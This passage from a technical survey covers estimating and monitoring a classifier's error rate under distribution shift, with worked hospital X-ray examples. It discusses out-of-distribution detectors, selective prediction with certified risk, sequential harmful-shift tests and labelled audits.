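| Optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 |
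| Critic on class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 |
| Critic on class scores, without the last term | 75.6% | 8.3 |

An estimator that is too high as often as it is too low would score about 50% in the first column, so the two confidence methods underestimated the error rate much more often than they overestimated it. The safer limit, however, is far above the true error rate on average, so a hospital that used it to decide when to withdraw a classifier would sometimes withdraw a good one.

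Rosenfeld and Garg predicted one exception. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network to remove features that show which distribution an input came from. Without those features, a critic that agrees on old inputs cannot disagree enough on new ones, so the measured disagreement is too low. For networks trained this way, the limit from class scores held in only 75% of cases, though this was still far above the 18% for thresholded confidence.

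### A foundation model as a second opinion

A critic learns from the deployed classifier's own features and may fail on the same inputs. FRAP, the method introduced in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adds a foundation model, a separate large model trained on broad data. The
main test uses CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes.

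CLIP's raw class scores are almost equal, so FRAP first sharpens them to match the deployed classifier's scores as closely as possible. It then guesses each image's true label by averaging the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. FRAP scores each image by how well the deployed classifier's probabilities agree with this guess, and chooses a threshold on labelled data as in thresholded confidence.

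Across 18 tests, FRAP had a mean absolute error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for thresholded transport, the next best method. FRAP's lead comes entirely from the four tests on CIFAR images, where its average error was 5.2 points and thresholded transport's was 12.0. Thresholded transport was better on the other 14 tests, with an average error of 5.2 points compared with 6.9 for FRAP. FRAP was the best method on six tests, but on MNIST digits it was off by 12.4 points, while the difference of confidences method was off by 2.0.

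Results for the same method also vary a lot between studies. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, thresholded transport was off by 9.6 points in the FRAP tests and by 1.7 in Lu and colleagues' tests. A lead of 0.2 points is small compared with differences like this. One possible reason for the difference is that the FRAP tests included networks saved at different stages of training.

The choice of foundation model and its settings affected the error by more than the method's lead. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised the average error to 7.32 points, but SigLIP with a fixed amount of sharpening lowered it to 5.65. Replacing the foundation model with random probabilities gave an error of 8.10 points, slightly below the 8.45 of ordinary thresholded confidence. CLIP's information about images therefore reduced the error by about 1.6 points on average. The reduction would probably be smaller for a chest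 X-ray classifier unless the foundation model classified X-rays well. None of the 18 tests used medical images.

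## Out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction

A predicted error rate applies to a whole batch, but a hospital may also have to decide which X-rays a doctor should check. Two kinds of method make this decision for each input. Out-of-distribution detection tries to find inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, and selective prediction lets a classifier abstain on some inputs. Both need a score for each input, which could be the input's distance from the training data.

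### Distance from one input to the training data

Batch distances compare two distributions, and a single input does not have one. A detector can instead measure how far the input's features are from those of the training inputs. Let z be the input's features, μ_c the average features of training class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the training features around their class averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

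M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training features usually vary along it. Suppose one class has average (0, 0), and its two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and are correlated at 0.9. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in Euclidean distance, but M is 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2), because the two features rarely move in opposite directions.

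The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from z to the k-th nearest training input, where the developer chooses k. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class. Suppose a class consists of two tight, equal-sized clusters at −5 and 5 on a single feature. An input at 0 lies on the class average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 even though no training input is near it, while its nearest-neighbour distance is about 5. With k = 1, a single odd training image can give a strange input a small distance, so developers often use a larger k.

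A detector flags an input if its distance is above a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of held-out inputs from the original source fall below it. With 1,000 held-out inputs, this is roughly the 950th smallest distance. If the correlated features above follow a Gaussian distribution, the threshold for M is about 6.0, so the detector passes (2, 2) and flags (2, −2). The detector will then flag 5% of ordinary inputs, but this choice of threshold doesn't fix the share of unusual inputs it will catch.

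### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them on a new scanner, and a detector flags exactly those 200.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The detector perfectly identifies images from the new scanner but hardly helps to find mistakes. The classifier is correct on nine in ten flagged images, and three quarters of its errors are on images that weren't flagged. A doctor who rechecked all 200 flagged images would find 20 errors, compared with an average of 16 in 200 images chosen at random.

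Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. A detector's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below that means the unusual inputs tend to get lower scores than the ordinary ones.

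The error AUROC instead compares wrong predictions with correct ones. In the table, the flag has an AUROC of 1 for detecting the new scanner but 0.53 for detecting errors, so readers need to know which two groups each AUROC compares.

The two tasks coincide when a new input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. If a classifier can only label images as cats or dogs, its answer for a photograph of an airplane must be wrong. A working detector of such inputs is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about errors.

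### The case against detectors built on classifiers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors are unreliable even for inputs from new classes. Feature distance measures whether an input has unusual features, and low confidence measures uncertainty about which known label applies, neither of which is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution.

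In their simplest experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but its training did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. The features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues also studied four networks trained on ImageNet. To test how well the networks' features could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both. Even the oracle misclassified some images in the harder collections, and they call this remaining error irreducible.

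Some of the error also came from features that don't help to recognize the new images. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for a given collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components chosen for one collection could work badly on another, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of images the classifier will receive.

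Confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an image is familiar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have several reasonable labels, which makes the classifier unsure about them even though they are familiar. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar images too. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

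Li and colleagues then examine the usual remedies:

- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers helped it to detect most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of the old classes by more than 10%.
- An extra class for "anything else" helped only when the new inputs resembled the examples used to train it.
- Disagreement within an ensemble of networks reflects uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as the training data grow. Unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer.
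- Larger networks with broader training did better, but the largest still had an irreducible error of over 5% on a hard collection of new classes.

Modelling the density of the training data does not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct model of the familiar inputs gives low density to values far from 0 in either direction, so it flags −2 as readily as 2 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left flags only large values and has an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better because the best rule also depends on where those inputs lie.

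This is a strong argument against expecting one detector to catch everything, but some of the evidence is weaker than it seems. The oracle's error is not strictly irreducible, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. One of the language tests also counts it as a failure when a detector accepts sentence pairs from SNLI as in-distribution, but SNLI has the same three labels as the classifier's training data, so the classifier may well label those pairs correctly. Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should detect a change or cope with it, and suggest that coping may be better for images from different hospitals.

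A deployment batch can provide some of the information these detectors lack. If most of its inputs come from a new source, a domain classifier trained on the batch can learn which features distinguish that source, much as the oracle does. It cannot do this for the first strange image that arrives, and the features it finds may be unrelated to errors.

### Later tests of new classes

A low AUROC can also result from a faulty test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector meant to flag memos as a new type of document. But memos were in both the network's training data and the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector, so treating them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

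Balachandran presents this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, which the corrected tests partly support. For four document classes properly held out of training, the detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91. A linear classifier trained with examples of the new class reached 0.96 to 0.99 on the same features. The detector therefore missed some of the information in the features, but it did far better than the detector for cats and dogs.

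How well a detector works depends heavily on how similar the new class is to the old ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers for a single kind of image. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, its detector based on a separate "teacher" network accepted about 1% of images of other kinds but 81% of images from new classes of the same kind. A chest X-ray classifier is unlikely to receive other kinds of images, but it may receive X-rays showing a new disease, which are harder to detect as unfamiliar.

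*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 out-of-distribution detection methods on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that a network's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well a detector built on it performed. A developer who retrains a classifier therefore has to test the detector again, even if the new version is more accurate.

### Skin images from two sources

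Some training methods are designed to suppress the differences that a detector needs. Domain-adversarial training rewards a network for producing features from which a second classifier cannot identify an image's source, so that the network doesn't rely on details of the camera or clinic.

Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, audited 13 skin-lesion networks trained in this way. Their labelled training images came from ISIC 2018, a public dermatology collection. The source they were meant not to recognize was PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs. Each network described a lesion with 16 features. The networks differed in the strength of an additional penalty intended to keep information about the lesion separate from information about its context.

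The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.40 for separating the smartphone photographs from ISIC test images, which is worse than guessing. Nearest-neighbour distances did about the same, at 0.41 to 0.42. In the five networks without the additional penalty, the smartphone photographs were closer to the training averages than the ISIC test images were, even though the ISIC images came from the same source as the training data. The median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6 for the smartphone photographs and 13.5 for the ISIC test images.

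The features still contained information about the source. Tran trained ordinary classifiers to predict it from the same 16 features, using labelled examples from both collections. Their AUROC ranged from 0.72 for linear classifiers to 0.81 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. (The difference between them also illustrates why a linear oracle does not show the limit of what features can reveal.)

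A batch comparison would have detected the change. An AUROC of 0.40 implies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of at least 0.10 between the two groups' Mahalanobis scores, because this distance is never smaller than the gap between the AUROC and 0.5. The 5% critical value is only 0.034 for groups of 5,067 and 2,298 images, the sizes in the audit. The detector fails because it flags only large distances, while a comparison of distributions also detects a shift when the new inputs are unusually close to the average.

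The audit's adversarial training used unlabelled images from PAD-UFES-20 as the source to hide, so the result may not apply to a source that the networks have never seen. The distance scores had an average AUROC of 0.83 for a network without adversarial training. But this was a single network with a different architecture and 2,048 features, so the comparison cannot show that adversarial training caused the failure. Tran used only one pair of sources and did not test whether distance could identify the misclassified lesions.

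### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier scores each input and answers only if the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If it answers 80 of 100 inputs and gets 2 of the 80 wrong, its selective risk is 2.5% at 80% coverage. Abstentions do not count as errors, so selective risk means little without the coverage.

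Suppose the classifier would get 10 of the 100 inputs wrong if it answered them all. We sort the inputs by the classifier's confidence and answer them in order, starting with the highest.

| Inputs answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If the classifier abstained at random, the curve would be flat at 10% on average. With a perfect score, it would stay at 0% up to 90% coverage, then rise to 10% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between a classifier's curve and this ideal the selective classification gap. Here it is 2.5 points at 80% coverage and 5.6 points at 90%.

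The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer lowers every confidence score without changing their order, average confidence predicts a higher error rate for the batch, but the curve stays the same. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, the usual recalibration method made confidence much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five networks, which can change the order, reduced the gap most.

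A batch distance gives all 100 inputs the same score, so it cannot be used to choose which ones to answer. The system can answer all of them, with a selective risk of 10%, or none. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also distinguishes methods that abstain on single inputs from methods, such as the testable learners described earlier, that can reject a whole test distribution. Rejecting a whole batch may be reasonable if most of its predictions are likely to be wrong, but here it would discard 90 correct answers to avoid 10 errors.

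### Confidence or distance as the score

*ShiftGuard* tested how well a distance measured for each input can rank the inputs. The study used one network trained on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The distance was between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, with each feature scaled by its standard deviation.

The error AUROC was 0.923 for confidence and 0.822 for distance. The 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy included 8 errors when ranked by confidence and 48 when ranked by distance. Ranking by a logistic regression that combined distance with confidence and entropy gave 34 errors, so adding distance made the ranking worse than confidence alone.

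The study also measured how much of the data the classifier could answer with a certified selective risk of at most 5%. For each of 21 thresholds per score, it counted the errors among the accepted calibration images and calculated an upper confidence limit on the true selective risk. It compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so it allowed each limit a failure probability of 0.05/315. This gives a probability of at least 95% that all the limits hold. For each score, it chose the threshold that accepted the most calibration images while keeping the limit at or below 5%. The table gives the resulting coverage on the test images.

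| Calibration images | Confidence | Distance | Confidence, entropy and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | None certified | None certified |
| 500 | 80.4% | None certified | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% | 80.6% |

A simple calculation explains the failures with 250 images. Even a threshold that lets through no errors has to accept at least 171 calibration images before the upper limit falls to 5%. At 70% coverage on the test images, 2.2% of the answers selected by distance were wrong, compared with 0.6% of those selected by confidence. At those rates, 171 images would contain about four errors with distance and one with confidence, so having no errors is much less likely with distance.

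All the test images were ordinary, so these results don't contradict Roschewitz and Glocker, whose distance check improved error estimates mainly where a classifier was confidently wrong about unfamiliar images. The results also come from a single training run, and a more refined distance might have ranked the errors better.

### Tests under shift

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many scores for selective prediction come from out-of-distribution detection, and calls covariate shift an underexplored challenge for selective classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of such shift with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and with tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. As the corruption grew stronger, accuracy on the inputs the classifiers answered fell further below the ideal at the same coverage. Accuracy also fell short of the ideal on the slides from the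 new hospital. The classifiers made more mistakes with high confidence, so abstaining on the least confident inputs removed fewer of the errors.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how often certified thresholds fail after a shift. Their language models chose among listed options, for example assigning a customer's message to one of 77 topics. The shifts included new subjects, changed class frequencies and reworded options. They certified thresholds for a selective risk of 10% on labelled data that included two other shifts as practice, then tested three training runs of each model on nine shifted datasets, for 27 tests per model.

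With confidence as the score, selective risk exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests for a small model and in 5 for a larger one. A learned score that also used the number of options and the top option's lead reduced these counts to 5 and 3, with average coverages of 38% and 56%. The certificates were meant to hold with 90% probability, so if they had carried over to the new data, we would expect at most about three failures in 27, apart from sampling noise in the tests.

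On two of the datasets, no threshold could have helped the small model much, because even among the 5% of decisions in which it was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. Their full method abstained on only about 40% of these questions.

Distance was almost useless for finding errors in this study. A score based only on nearest-neighbour distances detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the small model and 0.50 for the larger one, and no threshold on it could be certified at 10%. Adding distances to the learned score raised the number of failures, summed over three risk targets, from 16 to 20 for the small model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one.

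Saeed and colleagues explain that training on the practice shifts made the score predict likely errors on distant inputs. This was correct for some new datasets, but not for an easy set of unfamiliar topics or for knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the models confidently answered wrongly. A distance-to-error map fails in the same way when distance and error are related differently under a new kind of shift.

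Robustness is another alternative to distance, alongside confidence. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, scored each prediction by how much the classifier's parameters could change before the prediction changed. They compared this score with confidence and other measures on 14 small tabular datasets, using the average accuracy over all levels of abstention.

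For a simple probabilistic classifier, the robustness score was the best on 6 datasets under ordinary conditions. It was the best on 9 when Detavernier and De Bock trained the classifier on only 50 rows and randomly altered a fifth of the feature values in those rows. This shift was artificial, and each type of model needs its own method for calculating the score. They have not yet extended it to image classifiers.

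### How a shift weakens a selective guarantee

Let c be the coverage on the calibration distribution and m the error mass, which is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. Selective risk is m/c. In the earlier example, c is 0.80 and m is 0.02.

Suppose the inputs undergo a covariate shift with total variation distance d. For each input x, the probability of a wrong answer is η(x) if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average can rise by at most d, just as the overall error rate can. Coverage can fall by at most d. If c is greater than d, then

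selective risk after the shift ≤ (m + d) / (c − d)

With d = 0.1, the limit is 0.12 / 0.70 = 17.1%, almost seven times the original 2.5%.

This limit is slightly too pessimistic, because the two worst cases cannot occur together. Out of 100 inputs, a distance of 0.1 allows the shift to replace 10. If it replaces 10 correctly answered inputs with 10 that the system answers wrongly, coverage stays at 80% and 12 answers are wrong, which gives a selective risk of 15%. If the system abstains on the 10 new inputs instead, only 2 of 70 answers are wrong, or 2.9%. Counting the gains and losses separately gives a sharper limit:

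selective risk after the shift ≤ (m + d) / c = old selective risk + d / c

The overall error rate can rise by at most d, but selective risk can rise by up to d/c, which grows as coverage falls. If the system answered only the 40 inputs it was most confident about, its selective risk would be 0% before the shift, but the upper limit after the shift would be 25%. Abstaining more often lowers the measured risk but doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee, because a few confidently wrong answers make up a larger share of the answers when there are fewer of them.

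Certified thresholds leave little room for such a shift. With 1,000 calibration images, the confidence threshold in *ShiftGuard* had an upper limit of 4.04% on its error rate at about 85% coverage, which is 0.96 points below the guaranteed 5%. Multiplying this margin by the coverage shows that the guarantee holds only up to a total variation distance of about 0.008.

The actual rise in selective risk may be much smaller than the limit allows. In the earlier example with three groups of X-rays, suppose the system answers for patients who stand or sit and abstains for those in bed. At the first hospital, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. At the second hospital, where more patients are in bed, coverage falls to 70% but selective risk remains 2%. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the sharper limit would allow a selective risk of up to 24.2%. Abstention works well here because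 the shift adds only inputs that the system does not answer.

Neither limit applies if the relation between images and labels changes too, as at the fourth hospital in that example.

Under covariate shift, importance weights can give a more useful guarantee than a distance if the calibration sample contains every kind of new input. The system estimates its selective risk on the new inputs by dividing the total weight of the calibration inputs it answers wrongly by the total weight of all those it answers. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses such weights in a method for controlling selective risk.

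A system can meet a risk target by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires a minimum coverage. Its method checks the risk on labelled calibration inputs and the coverage on unlabelled deployment inputs, and issues a certificate only if it can guarantee both.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued certificates in 583 settings when given the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. They found no violations in either case. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact showed statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a real change in a question-answering system's material, from Wikipedia articles to news stories, and it did not certify any threshold.

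## Using the estimate as a monitor during deployment

A hospital needs more than a predicted error rate of 13% to decide whether to keep using a classifier. It has to decide in advance how many errors it can accept, how certain it needs to be, and what it will do if the estimate is too high or too uncertain.

### Windows, limits and responses

A monitor compares a window of recent inputs with the calibration sample. Leest and colleagues use consecutive days or weeks as windows. A window can also be a fixed number of inputs, which suits a distance-to-error map because the map is valid only for the batch size used to fit it.

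Averaging over a longer window makes the estimate steadier but delays the alarm. Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays a day and the error rate suddenly jumps from 5% to 25%. The average error rate over the last 500 X-rays takes two and a half days to reach 15%, while the average over the last 100 takes half a day. But the share of errors varies by chance more than twice as much in a window of 100 as in one of 500.

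The limit can be fixed, such as an accuracy of 80%, or relative to the calibration sample, such as an error rate five percentage points higher than on that sample. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) allows both. A relative limit is itself uncertain, because the calibration error rate comes from a finite sample.

Comparing the limit with the whole prediction interval, rather than only the predicted error rate, allows for uncertainty. The table shows this comparison for the straight-line map from the earlier X-ray example, with a limit of 15%.

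| Distance | Predicted error | 95% interval | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.3% | 1.4% to 11.3% | Continue |
| 0.15 | 13.2% | 8.7% to 17.7% | Label a sample |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 15.1% to 24.9% | Hand over to radiologists |
| 0.50 | None (outside the fitted range) | None | Hand over and label a sample |

At a distance of 0.15, the error rate could be above or below the limit. Waiting for more X-rays helps if the window is not yet full, or if the distance varies a lot from one window to the next. But different shifts at the same distance cause different numbers of errors, and only labels can resolve that uncertainty.

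What the hospital should do in the meantime depends on how much harm the software's errors could do. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, the hospital can leave the software running while someone labels a sample. If the software alone decides which patients go home, the hospital should have a person take over sooner.

### Any shift or a harmful one

A test for any shift looks for a change in the distribution of inputs. A test for a harmful shift looks for a rise in the error rate of more than some tolerance ε, so the hypothesis it tries to reject is

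err(deployment) ≤ err(calibration) + ε

With enough inputs, a test for any shift detects even trivial changes, so a busy hospital would get constant alarms. In a test for harm, more data help determine whether the rise in error rate exceeds ε without making an alarm over a harmless change more likely.

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the difference with labelled digits. They trained a network on clean MNIST images, then altered the test images and counted a change as harmful if the error rate rose by more than 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them was not consistently harmful, but moving them within the image was, even though a person would probably consider that the mildest change.

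A map from distance to error rate lets a monitor test for harmful shifts instead of any shift. On the fitted line, a distance of 0.177 corresponds to an error rate of 15%, so an alarm set at that distance goes off when the predicted error rate reaches 15%. SafeML also sets thresholds on distance, but here the threshold is calculated from an error rate that the hospital chose. The alarm is only as accurate as the map, however, and a harmless new scanner can still trigger it.

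### The Suitability Filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that assumes a classifier's accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, and returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean that the classifier is doing badly or that there were too few inputs to tell. Most other monitors assume that a classifier is working until there is evidence that it is not.

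The filter works in three steps:

1. On labelled held-out data, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier is right about an input. It uses 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence and the lead of the top class over the next.
2. Average these predicted probabilities over the labelled test data and over the deployment batch. The averages are the two estimated accuracies.
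3. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the deployment average is lower by more than m.

Suppose the averages are 90% on 1,000 test images and 88% on 500 deployment images, the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and m is 5 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. The 2-point drop is smaller than the margin by 3 points, or 2.7 standard errors, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 50 deployment images, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the same averages give an inconclusive result.

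The guarantee against wrongly returning "suitable" requires the predicted probabilities to be calibrated on the deployment inputs as well as the old ones. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible to ensure without assumptions about the shift, and they designed the filter for covariate shift only. As a remedy, they suggest labelling a small deployment sample and correcting the margin:

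corrected margin = m + (overestimate on test data) − (overestimate on deployment data)

If the filter estimates 88% accuracy on the deployment sample but the labels show 82%, the overestimate is 6 points. With no overestimate on the test data, the corrected margin is 5 − 6 = −1. The filter then returns "suitable" only if the estimated accuracy is significantly more than one point higher than on the test data. It correctly doesn't return "suitable" here, since the true drop of 8 points exceeds the margin. But with 100 labels, the measured overestimate has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which can easily be larger than the margin.

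Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction and with a margin of 0. They ran nearly 29,000 tests on a classifier of land use in satellite images. The filter never returned "suitable" in the 8,400 tests where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and it returned "suitable" in over 80% of those where accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. These are good results on real changes of time and place, but the tests are far from independent because they reuse 46 groups of images with three versions of the classifier and different splits of the reference data.

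A margin of 0 would also be impractical for a hospital. If accuracy had not changed, the filter would return "suitable" only about 5% of the time, because that result would require evidence of an improvement.

### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 1 harmless window in 20. If a hospital runs it weekly, every window is harmless, and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

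One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, which gives each of the 52 about 0.1%. If the monitor has no planned end, the shares have to shrink over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider halving the share at each test. Starting from a total of 10%, the twentieth test may raise a false alarm only about once in ten million times, so an alarm requires overwhelming evidence. In their simulations, the resulting limits did not tighten as data accumulated. Dividing the rate also makes the tests stricter than necessary when each test reuses earlier data, because their false alarms tend to coincide.

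Sequential methods instead keep a running measure of the evidence, which the hospital can check at any time. In a simple version, the hospital starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. It multiplies the capital by 2.8 after each wrong prediction and by 0.8 after each correct one. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the bet is unfavourable. In both cases, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the error rate is 25%, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 40 predictions on average. If the rate rises to only 15%, these stakes are too high and the capital tends to shrink, so practical methods adjust or mix the stakes.

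Podkopaev and Ramdas use such methods to compute a lower limit on the deployment error rate that holds at all times with high probability. Their monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the calibration error rate plus the tolerance. It needs labels, though they may arrive late, and it makes no assumption about the type of shift.

When the error rate varies, the limit applies to its average since the monitor started, which can greatly delay alarms. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% for 400 days and then 25%, the average takes another 400 days to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to avoid this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ steps on average, where δ is each test's false-alarm rate. With δ = 5% that is only 20 steps, so δ has to be much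 smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the shift is more harmful.

### Sequential detection without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict the classifier's error on each input when labels are missing. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to flag inputs that are likely to have a high error. It uses labelled data to choose the flagging threshold that catches the most high-error inputs while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%.

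Suppose 10% of calibration inputs have a high error. The second model correctly flags 9% of all calibration inputs and wrongly flags another 2%, for a total of 11%. Later it flags 20% of deployment inputs. If wrong flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, at least 18% of deployment inputs have a high error. The method subtracts an allowance for chance, using a bound that is valid at all times, and raises an alarm if the result is still clearly above 10%.

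A more sensitive version, which Amoukou and colleagues used for their main results, compares the 18% with the 9% of calibration inputs that the model flagged correctly. This version can raise a false alarm when errors have become easier to recognize but no more common, because the 9% excludes the high-error calibration inputs that the model missed.

In tests on thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

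In a test on US census data, an income classifier was trained in each state and applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging detected 1% of harmful shifts. Missing about half of them is less serious than it sounds, because the tolerance was 0, so even a tiny rise in error counted as harmful.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrong flags do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in about half of their cases, and that violations in the rest were often below one percentage point. A new scanner could violate the assumption more seriously if it makes images look difficult without causing the classifier to make mistakes.

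The same problem affects a sequential monitor that uses a distance-to-error map. Sequential methods limit false alarms caused by chance, but if the map overestimates the error rate by 5 percentage points every week, more data will only make a false alarm more likely.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and colleagues, working in safety engineering, divide the possible causes of a wrong answer into three layers. Model fit covers errors that occur even under good conditions, input quality covers problems such as rain, darkness or a blurred lens, and scope compliance covers use outside the conditions the system was built for. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (2018) attributes any error in a test situation beyond the model-fit error to input quality. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of clear images and 6% of foggy ones, fog accounts for 5 percentage points.

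An uncertainty wrapper is a program around the classifier that uses these layers to estimate the uncertainty of each answer. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes how the wrapper uses a decision tree to divide the intended scope into areas of similar uncertainty, such as "rain at night". The wrapper estimates the error rate in each area from labelled data. To avoid underestimating the error, it can use an upper confidence limit. For example, with 6 errors in 300 images from one area, the error rate is 2% and the 95% upper limit is 3.9%.

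A separate model estimates the probability that the system is outside its scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of checking a car's GPS position when the classifier knows only one country's traffic signs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) estimates this probability with a function that rises with time, because cars cross borders and countries redesign their stop signs.

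If every answer outside the scope counts as wrong, the two estimates combine as

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − error within scope) × (1 − probability of being out of scope)

With 3.9% and 1%, the result is 4.9%.

Farhad and colleagues place SafeML's distances in the scope-compliance layer, since a large distance suggests that the inputs no longer resemble the training data. To convert the distance into the probability this layer needs, the developer would have to learn how often inputs are out of scope at each distance. A distance-to-error map gives a different probability. SCUE, for example, predicts the total error rate, which already includes mistakes caused by fog, so adding it to a wrapper that has its own estimate for fog would count those mistakes twice.

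### Checking the map with a labelled audit

The most direct way to check a predicted error rate is to label a random sample of the deployment inputs and count the mistakes. If the classifier is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, the 95% interval for its error rate is about 4.9% to 17.6%. The lower limit is the error rate at which ten or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which ten or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

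This audit is consistent with the map's prediction of 13.2% at a distance of 0.15, but it confirms it only weakly, because it would also be consistent with a prediction of 6%. It would refute a prediction of 25%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels, so 40 errors in 400 inputs would narrow it to about 7% to 13%.

The sample has to be random. If doctors label only the images they find suspicious, they will probably overestimate the error rate, and they will miss the confident mistakes that a distance or a confidence score also misses. An audited window can be added to the labelled shifted batches used to fit the map. It is more valuable than a blurred copy of old images because it comes from a real shift.

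### Combining a few labels with many predictions

An audit of 100 images does not use the thousands of unlabelled ones. Prediction-powered inference does, with the help of any model that predicts errors:

estimate = share of errors in the audit + ω × (average predicted error on all inputs − average predicted error in the audit)

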